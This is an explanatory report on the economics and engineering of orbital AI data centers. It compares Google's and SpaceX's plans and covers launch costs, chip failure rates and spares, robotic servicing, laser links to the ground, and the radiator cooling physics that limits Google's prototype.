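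Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that it makes sense to start before launch is cheap because a project of this size takes so long to develop. If Google waited until prices fell, it would still need years to learn how its chips behave in orbit and how to fly satellites close together. One small satellite on a shared rocket, followed by two more, must be a tiny expense for a company that is spending about $200 billion this year, nearly all of it on the ground.

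Google is also paying for other ways to power its data centers. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues mention an agreement with Kairos Power, which is developing small nuclear reactors; a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which hopes to build a fusion power plant; and a geothermal project with Fervo, which began operating in 2023. Fusion is at least as speculative as computing in orbit, since nobody has yet run a commercial fusion plant. Geothermal power already works, and the reactors rely on fission, which engineers have used for seventy years. All three would supply steady power day and night, which is the main advantage of a dawn-dusk orbit, and the chips would stay where technicians can replace them. If even one becomes cheap and plentiful by the mid-2030s, Google will have much less reason to put its data centers in space, even if the satellites perform well.

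## The view that orbital data centers will pay within a few years

Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, expects orbital computing to pay much sooner than Google does. According to van Berkel, Musk estimated in October 2025 that space would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years. He calculated that launching a million tons of satellites a year, with each ton supplying 100 kW of computing, would add 100 GW of capacity annually. He thought this capacity would need no maintenance.

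The figure of 100 GW a year is well above both the tens of gigawatts that AI now draws worldwide and a forecast that van Berkel cites for new data centers in 2030. But Musk could be right about cost even if deployment falls far short of that figure. At his ratio, one gigawatt in orbit would take 10,000 tons of satellites, and it would only have to cost less than a gigawatt on the ground. Scale affects cost indirectly, because frequent launches should make each launch cheaper.

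### Why SpaceX thinks it can be early

SpaceX made a fuller argument to investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on June 1, shortly before it first sold shares to the public. The argument starts with US electricity generation, which grew by 0.1% a year from 2008 to 2023 and by less than 3% a year from 2023 to 2025. SpaceX considers this far too slow for AI.

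SpaceX also has a precedent in Starlink, which it built with its Falcon rockets once it could reuse them. Within three years of the first launch in 2019, Starlink was the largest satellite network in low Earth orbit. SpaceX's internet and phone services brought in $11.4 billion in 2025, nearly three times as much as its space business. SpaceX sees a computing satellite as a modified Starlink satellite, since it already mass-produces satellites with solar panels and laser links and steers thousands of them to avoid collisions.

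SpaceX's design also avoids the hardest part of Google's, because each satellite could run a large model without help from its neighbors. SpaceX plans to give each one about 120 kW of computing, which van Berkel notes is what a modern rack of AI chips uses, and one rack is enough to run a large model. SpaceX names inference as a suitable workload. Unlike Google, it already has a satellite network with links to the ground, Starlink, and it would send the answers there by laser.

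The argument from speed is weaker for SpaceX than for most companies, because SpaceX builds quickly on the ground. It opened the first part of its Colossus data center in 122 days and the first part of Colossus II in 91, whereas a new 100-megawatt site typically takes about two years. Griessel (2026), in *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner*, reports that the company also aims to have 5 to 10 GW of capacity on the ground by 2027. A company that expected orbit to be cheaper by 2028 might still build all this because it needs the capacity now, but SpaceX is not relying on orbit becoming cheaper that soon.

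### The first satellite

SpaceX calls its planned network Starmind and the first satellite AI1. According to SpaceX's web page *Starmind*, AI1 will be 70 meters across and 20 meters tall, and will supply its chips with 120 kW on average and 150 kW at peak. Quartz (2026) reported that the solar panels also produce 150 kW, at 250 watts per square meter. They must cover about 600 square meters. At peak, the chips use all the power the panels produce, so the rest of the satellite has to run on batteries.

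The design has changed quickly. In March 2026 Musk showed an illustration of a satellite that would be more than 170 meters long if the drawing was to scale, according to the SpaceNews article *SpaceX offers details on orbital data center satellites*. He also described later satellites with a megawatt of power. By June the first model had shrunk to 70 meters. Techstrong IT reports that SpaceX has since agreed to develop AI1 with Nvidia, using Nvidia's Vera processors and Rubin AI chips.

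SpaceX describes its AI satellites as more streamlined than the Starlinks it builds now. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, told Scientific American that the AI satellites look much larger and more complicated, and that elaborate cooling systems add ways to fail. Both descriptions may be fair, because AI1 could do without much of a Starlink's radio equipment but has to shed far more heat than any Starlink now in service.

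In the June filing, SpaceX said it expected to begin deployment "as early as 2028". Later that month, *SpaceX names its AI Orbital Data Center satellite constellation* (Zlatev, 2026) reported that prototypes would fly in early 2027 and that volume production would start by the end of that year at a new factory in Texas. SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, repeated in September that the first satellites would launch in 2027. These dates are consistent if the 2027 satellites are mainly tests. But if regular deployment starts in 2028, SpaceX will have only months to bring its costs below those on the ground if it is to meet Musk's estimate.

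### The assumptions behind the date

Musk's 100 kW per ton means 10 kg of satellite for each kilowatt of computing. SpaceX puts AI1 at 70 kW per ton, or 14.3 kg per kilowatt, so a million tons of AI1s would supply 70 GW instead of 100. Turyshev estimates 34 to 59 kg for each kilowatt delivered to the chips, with the panels, batteries and radiators alone accounting for 29 kg. SpaceX's Starlink satellites give some reason to think it can do better, since they already weigh only about 20 kg per kilowatt of solar output. However, AI1 must also carry a rack of AI chips and its cooling system, and it has not flown.

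SpaceX aims to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99%, from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram to $185 or less. That is almost exactly the level Google is waiting for, so the two companies roughly agree on how cheap launch has to be, though they disagree about when it will get there.

The cost of launching a gigawatt of computing depends on the satellite's mass multiplied by the launch price:

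| Mass per kilowatt delivered to the chips | At $200 per kg | At $1,000 per kg | At $3,200 per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg (Musk) | $2 billion | $10 billion | $32 billion |
| 14.3 kg (AI1) | $3 billion | $14 billion | $46 billion |
| 34 kg (Turyshev, low) | $7 billion | $34 billion | $109 billion |
| 59 kg (Turyshev, high) | $12 billion | $59 billion | $189 billion |

The last column is close to the list price of a full Falcon 9. The middle column is the current cost given in an April NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2026), and that figure is probably a best case.

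Epoch AI estimates that a data center on the ground costs about $14 billion per gigawatt, excluding the computing hardware. At AI1's mass and $200 per kilogram, launch would use about a fifth of that sum, leaving $11 billion to build the satellites. At $1,000 per kilogram, launch would use all of it. Even the first column makes orbit look somewhat more competitive than it is, because a satellite in low Earth orbit lasts about five years and a building lasts much longer.

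Starship, the large rocket that SpaceX is developing to replace the Falcon, also has to fly very often. SpaceX designed the current version to carry 100 tons, enough for about 7 megawatts of AI1s. One gigawatt would take around 143 launches, roughly as many as the Falcons made in 2025. Musk's million tons a year would take 10,000 launches, more than one an hour, although future versions of Starship may carry twice as much. By March 2026 SpaceX had launched about 7,400 tons in total.

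Starship has made progress since the filing. *Is Starmind Realistic?* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that it put satellites into orbit for the first time on September 28, releasing 26 Starlinks, and that in November the launch tower caught its upper stage after an orbital flight. Catching the upper stage is a necessary step toward reusing the whole rocket, but SpaceX will need many more flights to show how cheaply and quickly it can reuse it.

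A radiator's heat output rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. A surface at 370 kelvin (97 °C) radiates 2.3 times as much heat per square meter as one at 300 kelvin (27 °C), so a hotter radiator can be smaller and lighter. According to van Berkel, Musk wrote in January 2026 that AI chips can operate at 370 kelvin. The radiator must be cooler than the chips for heat to flow into it, so with chips at 370 kelvin it would have to run somewhat below that temperature.

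The satellite Musk showed in March had a radiator of about 100 square meters. If both faces radiated perfectly and absorbed no heat from the Sun or the Earth, it could shed 120 kW at about 48 °C. A real radiator would have to run hotter to shed that much, but the size is not implausible. Musk has called the debate about radiators "bizarre" because SpaceX already cools 10,000 satellites, though each of those produces much less heat than AI1 would.

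The maintenance savings Musk claims are smaller than they seem. Van Berkel estimates that labor and maintenance at a one-gigawatt site on the ground cost $0.2 billion to $0.3 billion a year. SpaceX plans to test its chips thoroughly before launch and to move work away from any that fail in orbit, where nobody can replace them. Epoch AI prices the hardware for one gigawatt at $30 billion, so losing an extra 1% of it each year would cost about $0.3 billion and cancel the savings.

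SpaceX was more cautious with investors than Musk had been. It told them that computing satellites at scale need a fully reusable Starship to make economic sense, and that it could not promise to meet its goals for the rocket on time, or at all. Gizmodo, citing Reuters, quoted another warning that orbital computing "may not achieve commercial viability". Companies fill investor filings with warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the general ones don't mean much. The warning about Starship is more informative because the early date depends on that rocket meeting its goals.

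### Permission for a million satellites

On January 30, 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites to use radio, for permission to launch up to a million satellites. Three days later, SpaceX completed its purchase of xAI, Musk's AI company. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the satellites would fly between 500 and 2,000 km up and communicate mainly by laser.

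Amazon, which is building a rival internet network, called the plan speculative and unlikely to happen. SpaceX replied in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) with a sample layout of 998,240 satellites, half of them in sun-synchronous orbits. The other half would be in orbits tilted about 30 degrees from the equator, where regular periods of shadow would remove much of the advantage that SpaceX claims for orbit.

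The FCC approved SpaceX's application on November 25, 2026. According to Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, 10% of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. Normally an operator must launch half its satellites within six years and all of them within nine. In its *Waiver Requests*, SpaceX had asked to be exempt from those normal deadlines, arguing that it would use radio only as a backup and would not keep others off the frequencies. The FCC instead made the deadlines much looser. Approval removes a legal obstacle, but it is little evidence that orbital computing is close, since the license requires only one satellite in the first seven years.

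Adding 100 GW a year, the rate Musk describes, would take about 833,000 AI1s annually, so SpaceX would also reach the limit of a million satellites in a little over 14 months. To sustain that rate, it would need the megawatt satellites he mentioned in March or another license.

### Starcloud and other entrants

Starcloud made the case for orbital data centers before SpaceX did, and Van Berkel credits its 2024 white paper with first setting out the idea. Starcloud claimed they would have cheap solar power, lower cooling costs because radiators need no cooling plant, and almost unlimited room to grow. The cooling claim is the most doubtful because it does not address how much the radiators would weigh.

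The company's first satellite, which carried an Nvidia H100, launched on a Falcon 9 with 17 other payloads, according to Payload's *Space Station, Data Center Tech Launches on Bandwagon-4*. It flew to a mid-inclination orbit, so it tested the chip but not operation on nearly constant solar power. NPR reports that the satellite ran a Google model but doesn't say for how long.

Starcloud next planned to launch Starcloud-2, its first commercial satellite, and to offer customers round-the-clock computing from 2026. Continuous operation would be a harder test than producing a first answer from orbit, because the chips would have to stay cool all day. The company's larger plans depend on SpaceX's Starship rocket. Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, told investors, "If you don't think Starship's going to work, don't invest in us".

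SpaceX lists an article by Johnston among the sources of market data in its stock-market filing, so the two companies' optimism is not entirely independent.

Smith reports that the Secure World Foundation, which studies the sustainable use of space, lists nine companies with plans for orbital data centers, five of them American. Only SpaceX has FCC approval so far. GeekWire names Sophia Space and Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, among the companies pursuing the market, and Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) adds a company called Orbital.

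Blue Origin took a milder position than Amazon on SpaceX's application. According to SpaceX, Blue Origin accepted that several operators could share low Earth orbit and asked the FCC to state on the license that SpaceX had no exclusive right to any part of that orbit. One would expect this position from a company that wants room for its own satellites, but it does not show when they might fly.

Newsweek also describes a race with China, but the Chinese research that van Berkel reviews is less ambitious than that suggests. A Tsinghua University team proposed a layered network of computing satellites but gave few numbers, and those were far too small for an AI data center. A group from Hangzhou described cooperative computing in space as still at an early stage. These are academic papers, so they are a poor guide to what Chinese companies or the government may be planning.

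### SpaceX as Google's supplier

SpaceX would place its satellites much farther apart than Google would. In SpaceX's sample layout, each sun-synchronous orbit holds more than 11,000 satellites in a single ring, about 4 km apart. Google wants gaps of a few hundred meters or less so that its satellites can work as one machine. SpaceX can start with a simpler system if customers mainly want inference, but its first satellites will be much less useful if customers want to train large models in orbit.

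The companies also have different incentives when they predict dates. SpaceX's AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025, and the company was about to sell shares when it presented AI1. SpaceX also spent $3 billion that year developing Starship, which will need a great deal of cargo to justify the expense. Predicting an early date for orbital computing helps SpaceX sell shares and justify its spending on Starship. Google has no rocket that needs cargo and can pay for a small research project indefinitely, so it loses little by being cautious.

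Google is also a large customer of SpaceX. It bought the prototype's launch, and it has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for computing, according to James, a writer for Tom's Hardware. SpaceX has no computing satellites yet, so for now that computing must be on the ground.

Each year since 2023, SpaceX has launched more than 80% of all mass sent to orbit. Unless a strong competitor appears, it can keep much of the saving from a cheaper rocket as profit. SpaceX launches its own satellites at cost, while Google pays the price SpaceX charges. Orbital computing could therefore become worthwhile for SpaceX years before it does for Google, even if their satellites were equally good.

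## The view that most computing will stay on the ground

Most of the doubters accept that chips can run in orbit. Brandon Lucia of Carnegie Mellon told NPR that the idea sounds "very sci-fi" but that researchers have already proven much of the technology. Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, considers orbital data centers feasible as spacecraft. Both doubt that orbital data centers can easily compete with those on the ground, where staff can fix what breaks and install newer chips. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, ridiculed the idea at a conference and said we're "not there yet", according to Futurism's *Crunching Numbers in Space*. Altman is a rival of Musk, so the engineering arguments deserve more weight than his opinion.

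### Repair and spare chips

Lucia's estimate that upkeep becomes 10 or 100 times as hard is a rough judgment, and he concluded from it that "there has to be a big payoff". If nobody can reach a satellite, its owner has to pay up front to launch spare chips. Google also proposes spare hardware. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe it as the simplest solution and call replacement by technicians "obviously impracticable in space". They also mention research on software that tolerates network faults, for example by having chips exchange less data.

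Operators on the ground need spares too. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, used two and a half years of error records from the Delta supercomputer to project that larger systems would need 5% to 20% extra capacity to handle failures of their graphics processors (GPUs). But spares on the ground only have to fill in until a repair is finished, while a satellite's spares have to cover every failure for the rest of its life.

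The number of spares depends on how often chips fail, and published rates differ widely. Meta recorded 466 failures in 54 days while training its Llama 3 models, 78% of them due to hardware, according to *AIReSim* (2026). Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) gives the cluster's size as 16,384 H100s and derives a failure rate of about 9% a year. Including all the hardware failures would give a rate closer to 15%, so the 9% presumably includes only failures of the chips and their memory.

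Newer figures look better. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Faults in the GPUs and their memory caused about 32% of these interruptions. Assuming the usual eight GPUs per server, that is a fault rate of about 3% per GPU per year. Many interrupted chips work again after a restart, so the share that fail permanently could be lower. But the operators aggressively removed malfunctioning GPUs, so the count would miss some bad chips.

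At the other extreme, IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). Those rates probably include failures of many parts besides the chips, but a satellite has many of those parts too.

Suppose a satellite must still have 48 working chips after five years. If each chip has a 9% chance of failing in any year, 62% will survive, so the satellite has to start with 77 chips, 29 of them spares.

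| Failure rate | Chips still working after five years | Chips to launch for 48 survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year (newer training job) | 86% | 56 |
| 9% a year (Forethought) | 62% | 77 |
| 2% a month (IBM's low figure) | 30% | about 161 |

These are averages, and about half of the satellites that started with 77 chips would end up with fewer than 48. To be 95% sure of ending up with at least 48, the owner would have to launch nearly 90 chips per satellite.

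A spare chip that stays off until needed takes up space and adds weight, but needs no additional solar panels or radiators. Forethought instead assumes that all the chips run from the start, so each failure leaves some of the power and cooling equipment unused. It allows for this by adding 38% to the cost of everything except the chips. This is a reasonable middle figure, because at a 9% failure rate the satellite would need about 25% more capacity to keep its average output over five years at the intended level, and 60% more to still produce that much at the end of the five years.

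A ground operator with the same failure rate would also have to buy about 45 replacements for every 100 chips over five years, so buying the spares is not entirely an extra cost of orbit. Forethought finds that even with the 38% penalty, orbit could roughly match the ground if launch fell to about $100 per kilogram, so the need for spares does not rule out orbital computing.

### Robots as an alternative to spares

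Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, works out what it would take to repair satellites in orbit. His example is a one-megawatt cluster of ten 100-kilowatt satellites, with an eleventh in reserve. The ten hold about 200 removable computing modules, each weighing 20 to 35 kg and using 5 kW. Robots would make around 400 swaps a year, about 70 to replace parts that had failed or worn out and the rest for planned upgrades.

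Swapping a module is harder than pulling a server out of a rack. A module that loses its cooling while running warms by about 0.4 °C a second and can overheat in roughly a minute, so the robot has to cut the module's power before disconnecting the coolant. It must also drain the electricity stored in the power circuits, which could otherwise damage the connector or the robot's gripper. Turyshev wants no more than one swap in 1,000 to need outside help, but at one gigawatt, with 400,000 swaps a year, that rate would still leave 400 a year that do.

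The robots, reserve satellite and stored parts raise the mass to about 50–75 kg per kilowatt, up from 34–59 kg in Turyshev's earlier estimate. New parts also have to be launched regularly, and his middle estimate is 6.6 tons a year per megawatt, or 6,600 tons a year for a gigawatt. At the $200 per kilogram that Google hopes for, launching them would cost $1.3 billion a year, more than twice the electricity bill of a gigawatt data center in Epoch AI's model. The owner could save much of that by upgrading less often.

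Sending people would cost even more. A crew of four to six would cost $500 million to $1.5 billion a year, according to *Robots, Not Astronauts, Will Have to Fix Space Data Centers* (Tomaswick, 2026). Van Berkel estimates the cost of all labor and maintenance at a gigawatt site on the ground at $200 million to $300 million.

Nobody has yet shown that robots can do this work routinely. NASA canceled OSAM-1, a mission to service a satellite in orbit, after problems with cost, technology and schedule. A newer servicing spacecraft, the Mission Robotic Vehicle, launched in July 2026, but *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) points out that the launch did not demonstrate a completed repair. OSAM-1's target was not built for servicing, but an orbital data center could have standard connectors and places for a robot to grip.

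For now, disposable satellites look more likely than serviceable ones. Operators may have to retire orbital data centers more often than other satellites because in-space servicing is underdeveloped, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's summary of a US Government Accountability Office report.

### Chips that age with their satellite

A chip can become a poor investment long before it breaks, because newer ones do more computing with the same power. Turyshev expects owners to want new chips every three to five years. On the ground, they can install them in the same building and reuse its power and cooling equipment. If robots cannot replace the chips in orbit, owners have to launch new solar panels and radiators along with the chips.

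Solar panels and radiators that last only as long as the chips would be expensive per year of use, even if they cost no more to build. In Epoch AI's model, a dollar spent on servers adds nearly twice as much to yearly costs as a dollar spent on buildings, which last longer. The yearly cost of each dollar spent on such panels and radiators would be closer to that of servers.

Turyshev measures these losses against a satellite that never fails. If satellites fail at a rate of 10% a year, the average one delivers about 3.9 years of computing during a five-year mission, so each year of computing costs 1.27 times as much. He calls this ratio the lifetime penalty. If new chips also improve by about 20% a year, computing on an old chip becomes worth less over time, and the combined penalty rises to 1.93.

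Most of that increase would also apply on the ground. At the same rate of improvement, chips that stay in a building for five years have a penalty of about 1.58, even if staff replace every failed chip with an identical one. Orbit is therefore about 22% worse than the ground in this comparison, rather than 93%. The ground operator can also upgrade after three years if a much better chip appears, and can start using it without waiting for a launch. At 20% a year, a chip loses nearly a tenth of its value during a six-month wait.

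An operator could reasonably let a satellite's chips and solar panels wear out together. Forethought assumes cheap silicon solar cells that lose 8% of their output each year, leaving 66% after five years. At the chip failure rate it assumes, 62% of the chips would still work by then, so the weaker panels could power nearly all of them. Because sunlight is free, the operator could also keep using old chips that would no longer be worth the cost of their electricity on the ground. An operator that planned for this could launch fewer spares and accept that each satellite would do less computing every year.

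### How much useful work a satellite does

Almost all the money for a satellite is spent before it does any computing, so idle time is expensive. Turyshev therefore compares designs by the computing they deliver over their lifetimes, which he calls delivered compute-years. He starts with the power available to the chips and allows for the chance that the satellite fails early. He then multiplies by effective utilization, the share of that capacity that goes to useful work.

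Errors lower utilization because a long job has to save its progress regularly and return to the last saved version after each error. Suppose a job spends one minute of every hour saving and has one error a day. The error takes ten minutes to recover from and, on average, loses half an hour of work. Saving and errors together then waste about 4% of the time. With ten errors a day, they would waste nearly 30%.

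A 100-kilowatt satellite running at full power for five years would deliver 500 kilowatt-years of computing. With 80% utilization and a 10% yearly failure rate, the expected amount is about 315. Ground data centers have idle time too, so only part of this shortfall is specific to orbit. But dividing the satellite's cost by the full 500 kilowatt-years will make orbital computing look much cheaper than it is.

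### Getting data to the ground

A data center on the ground can send data through optical fiber at any hour, but a satellite that uses a laser has to wait until it passes over a ground station. Clouds can block the beam, the atmosphere distorts it, and the station has to track the satellite as it moves quickly across the sky.

NASA's TBIRD (TeraByte Infrared Delivery) mission sent data from low Earth orbit at 200 gigabits per second in 2023. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues still described it as the leader in 2025, and in May 2026 Turyshev wrote that demonstrations had reached 100 to 200 gigabits per second.

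The average speed is much lower. In one of Turyshev's examples, a satellite with a 200-gigabit-per-second laser is in view of a station 20% of the time. Each of its four stations has clear skies half the time. If their weather is unrelated, there is a 94% chance that at least one is clear. Error correction and the time needed to re-establish the link reduce the useful data to 70%. The average is about 26 gigabits per second, an eighth of the peak.

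In this model, a single station would allow 14 gigabits per second, and eight would allow 28. The gain from four to eight is small because Turyshev keeps the share of time in view fixed at 20%. Stations spread around the world could raise that share, so the real gain might be larger. But he also assumes that a station is always free when a satellite needs it, which would be hard to arrange with thousands of satellites.

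The average speed limits communication intensity, the data exchanged with the ground per unit of computing energy. A satellite with one megawatt of computing at 80% utilization could exchange at most 14.8 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour. With the same laser, a 100-kilowatt satellite could exchange ten times as much per kilowatt-hour, and a ten-megawatt satellite a tenth as much.

Written answers fit easily within these limits. Even if an answer used only a tenth of a watt-hour, the one-megawatt satellite could exchange about 1.5 megabytes for it, hundreds of times the size of a page of text. A service that constantly searches large archives on the ground would be far less suitable. Training can also need little communication with the ground if the data are already in orbit, but sending up a large dataset could take a long time.

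Chat has a different problem because people expect an answer at once. Turyshev considers interactive services poor candidates for orbit, while Forethought calls inference "a natural fit" and notes that signals take only a few milliseconds to reach the ground. Forethought's argument is more convincing for text, but only if the satellite can always reach its users. Satellites that communicate only when passing over their own laser stations could not maintain that contact. They would need to relay messages through a network such as Starlink, whose satellites send data to one another by laser and to the ground by radio, which is less sensitive to clouds.

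Relaying large amounts of data could cost more than orbit saves on electricity. At 15 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour and 80% utilization, each kilowatt of computing would exchange about 105,000 gigabytes a year. Relaying that data at one cent per gigabyte would cost $1,050, compared with about $830 for a year of constant power on the ground at Epoch AI's price. Text would use a tiny fraction of that data, so relaying it would cost little.

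### Which work could move to orbit first

Turyshev divides computing in space into work on data that satellites collect, work inside a communications network, and general computing for users on Earth. He expects general computing to be the hardest to make competitive.

Processing satellite data in orbit has the strongest early case because it reduces the amount of data that must be sent to the ground. If an imaging satellite discards nine-tenths of its data as useless, the same link can deliver ten times as many useful pictures. Onboard computing can also let a spacecraft navigate or respond to a fault without waiting for instructions. The computing only has to improve the mission enough to justify the added weight and power. It does not have to be cheaper than computing in a data center on Earth, which could not do the same job in time or could not get the data.

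A satellite communications operator can add computing cheaply because it already pays for satellites, ground stations and staff. The chips could plan routes for data, store popular files closer to users or look for signs of a cyberattack. Most of the cost advantage disappears if the computing needs much larger solar panels or takes up capacity that paying customers would use.

SpaceX's AI1 satellites would get only part of this advantage. They could send their answers through Starlink but would still need their own panels, radiators and frames, which make up most of the mass SpaceX has to launch.

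General computing for users on Earth gains only sunlight and freedom from limits on the ground by being in orbit. The hardware has to be light enough, last long enough and stay busy enough to justify launching it, and the jobs also have to transfer little enough data. Turyshev thinks the best candidates are large calculations that can wait, such as rendering a film or running a simulation thousands of times with different starting values. These jobs are a small part of the market that SpaceX and Google have in mind. If text-based inference also works through a relay network, as seems likely, the market for orbital computing is much larger than Turyshev's list suggests.

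The two easier kinds of work could succeed without moving many data centers into orbit. Satellites collect a limited amount of data, and running a communications network takes a limited amount of computing. Early profits from this work would help companies learn to build better satellites, but they would be weak evidence that orbital data centers can compete for ordinary AI work.

### What the doubters and Google agree on

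Google's own staff share much of this caution. Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's global head of data center energy, said a few weeks after the prototype's launch that data centers in space could cost up to 100 times as much as those on Earth, according to TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?*. That multiple seems too high for a large system, though it is more plausible for a few specially built satellites. At Turyshev's highest mass figure without robots and the current list price of a full Falcon 9, launching a gigawatt data center would cost nearly $200 billion, more than four times the full cost of one on the ground.

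Beals forecasts no cost advantage within five years, which is consistent with all of Turyshev's calculations. Google and Turyshev also agree that launch must become far cheaper, and Google's paper lists repair and fast links to the ground among the unsolved problems.

Turyshev and Google differ mainly in where they would start. Turyshev's model favors satellites that process their own data, whereas Google is working directly toward general computing, the hardest case. Google's partner Planet, which operates a fleet of imaging satellites, could have a use for AI chips in orbit long before Google does.

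## Can the chips be kept cool?

An orbital data center has to run its chips all day, but Google's prototype can run a chip for only 15 to 20 minutes at a time. Brandon Lucia of Carnegie Mellon told NPR that using more power for computing means "dumping more heat into the confined environment inside of the satellite". How long the chips can run depends partly on how fast the satellite can get rid of that heat.

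### From the chip to the radiator

A TPU turns nearly all its electricity into heat within a small piece of silicon. The heat first crosses a thin layer of interface material, a paste or soft pad between the chip and a metal plate. This material fills the gaps between the two surfaces, which would otherwise touch at only a few points, even if they look flat. In a vacuum, unfilled gaps have no air to carry heat across.

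A heat pipe can then carry the heat from the plate to the radiator. The pipe is a sealed tube containing a little liquid, which evaporates at the hot end. The vapor flows to the cold end and condenses, and a wick draws the liquid back. Evaporation absorbs so much heat that a light tube can carry as much heat as a much heavier piece of solid metal. A copper bar carrying 1 kW over one meter, with a temperature drop of 20 °C, would weigh more than a ton.

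Larger satellites will probably need pumps as well. To remove 100 kW of heat using water that warms by 10 °C as it passes the chips, a satellite has to circulate about 2.4 kg of water per second. Doubling the flow would halve the warming and keep the chips cooler, but the pump would need up to eight times as much power. Turyshev counts this power as overhead because the solar panels have to supply it and the radiators have to shed it as heat.

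The radiator finally gives off the heat as infrared light, according to the Stefan–Boltzmann law:

P = εσAT⁴

P is the emitted power in watts, and A is the area of the radiating surface in square meters. T is its temperature in kelvins, which start at absolute zero, so 0 °C is about 273 K. The emissivity, ε, is the fraction of a perfect emitter's output that the surface emits, about 0.9 for a good radiator coating. σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power.

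### How large the radiator has to be

At 330 K (57 °C), a surface with an emissivity of 0.9 radiates 605 watts per square meter, so shedding 1 kW takes 1.65 square meters. At 370 K (97 °C), it radiates 956 watts per square meter, so 1.05 square meters are enough. The absolute temperature is only 12% higher, but the surface radiates 58% more heat because radiated heat rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature. A flat panel that radiates from both faces needs to be only half as large.

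A real radiator has to be larger because it also absorbs heat. A black surface absorbing 90% of full sunlight would take in 1,225 watts per square meter, more than it gives off even at 370 K, so it would warm the satellite. Engineers therefore use white or mirrored coatings, which reflect most sunlight but still emit infrared well, and try to keep the radiator edge-on to the Sun.

Heat from the Earth is harder to avoid. The Earth gives off about 240 watts of infrared per square meter, and a coating that emits infrared well also absorbs it well. The table shows the surface area needed to shed 1 kW at an altitude of 650 km in a dawn-dusk orbit, assuming a white coating that absorbs 15% of sunlight. The figures leave out sunlight reflected by the Earth, which is weak along the line between day and night.

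| Position of the surface | Heat absorbed per square meter | Area at 330 K | Area at 370 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside heat | 0 W | 1.65 m² | 1.05 m² |
| Edge-on to the Sun and the Earth | 52 W | 1.81 m² | 1.11 m² |
| Facing the Earth | 178 W | 2.34 m² | 1.28 m² |
| Facing the Sun | 256 W | 2.86 m² | 1.43 m² |

Outside heat is a bigger problem for a cooler radiator because the radiator emits less heat per square meter. A radiator facing the Sun needs 58% more area than one edge-on to it at 330 K, but only 29% more at 370 K. The dawn-dusk orbit helps because the Sun stays on the same side of the orbit, so a radiator can remain edge-on to both the Sun and the Earth all the way around.

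### What a hotter radiator does to the chip

A hotter radiator means a hotter chip. Turyshev adds up the temperature drops across the chip's packaging, the metal plate, the coolant loop and the radiator. If they total 30 °C, a radiator at 370 K would leave the chip at 127 °C, and one at 350 K would leave it at 107 °C. Fast processors generally have to stay well below the temperature that would destroy them. A hot chip leaks more current, which wastes power and produces more heat, and it may have to slow down to avoid errors. It also tends to wear out sooner, which is a serious drawback in orbit, where nobody can replace it.

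Musk's figure of 370 K was for the chips. With the same 30 °C drop from chip to radiator, the radiator would be at 340 K and would need 1.47 square meters per kilowatt, 40% more than at 370 K.

In principle, a heat pump could keep the chip cool and the radiator hot, as a refrigerator does. But a pump half as efficient as physics allows would need about 420 watts to move 1 kW of heat from 330 K to 400 K. The radiator would shrink from 1.65 to 1.09 square meters, including the area needed to shed the pump's own heat. At the efficiency Google's researchers assume for Starlink's solar cells, powering the pump would take another 1.4 square meters of cells, so the satellite would probably end up larger.

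### Why the prototype runs only briefly

Press accounts attribute the prototype's short runs to either heat or power. In *Google's orbital AI data center test packs four TPUs*, Haslam (2026) blamed overheating before NPR did.

| Account | Date | Length of a run | Reason given | Chips running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haslam | September 25 | 15 minutes | Overheating | Not specified |
| NPR | October 1 | 15 minutes | Heat management | "The chips" |
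| TechCrunch, via Stanciuc | October 30 | About 20 minutes | Power | One at a time |

The two earlier accounts agree, but this is weak evidence because both may have taken the figure from Google. Haslam's article appeared the day after Google announced the flight, and NPR quotes the same announcement. TechCrunch's account came after three weeks of checks in orbit. It may differ because engineers had learned more by then, or because a different person at Google gave the explanation.

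If heat limits how long the chip can run, the next satellites will need larger radiators to run for longer, but if power is the limit, larger radiators won't help without larger solar panels or batteries. Google could settle the question by publishing the chip's temperature and the battery's charge at the end of a run.

A 15-minute limit is about what one would expect if the satellite stores heat during a run and sheds it afterward. Suppose the chip and its supporting equipment give off 1 kW. In 15 minutes they produce 900 kilojoules, enough to warm 50 kg of aluminum by about 20 °C if no heat escapes. After an hour the aluminum would be 80 °C warmer, too hot for most electronics.

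With a small added radiator that sheds a steady 150 watts, the aluminum warms by 17 °C during the run, then takes 85 minutes to cool to its starting temperature. The satellite could therefore do one run in each orbit of about 100 minutes. At 330 K, edge-on to the Sun and the Earth, this radiator needs only 0.27 square meters of surface, compared with 1.81 for a chip that runs continuously.

Wax can store the same heat with less weight because it absorbs a lot of energy as it melts. About 4.5 kg of paraffin would absorb 900 kilojoules. The aluminum may still be the better choice if it is already part of the satellite's frame.

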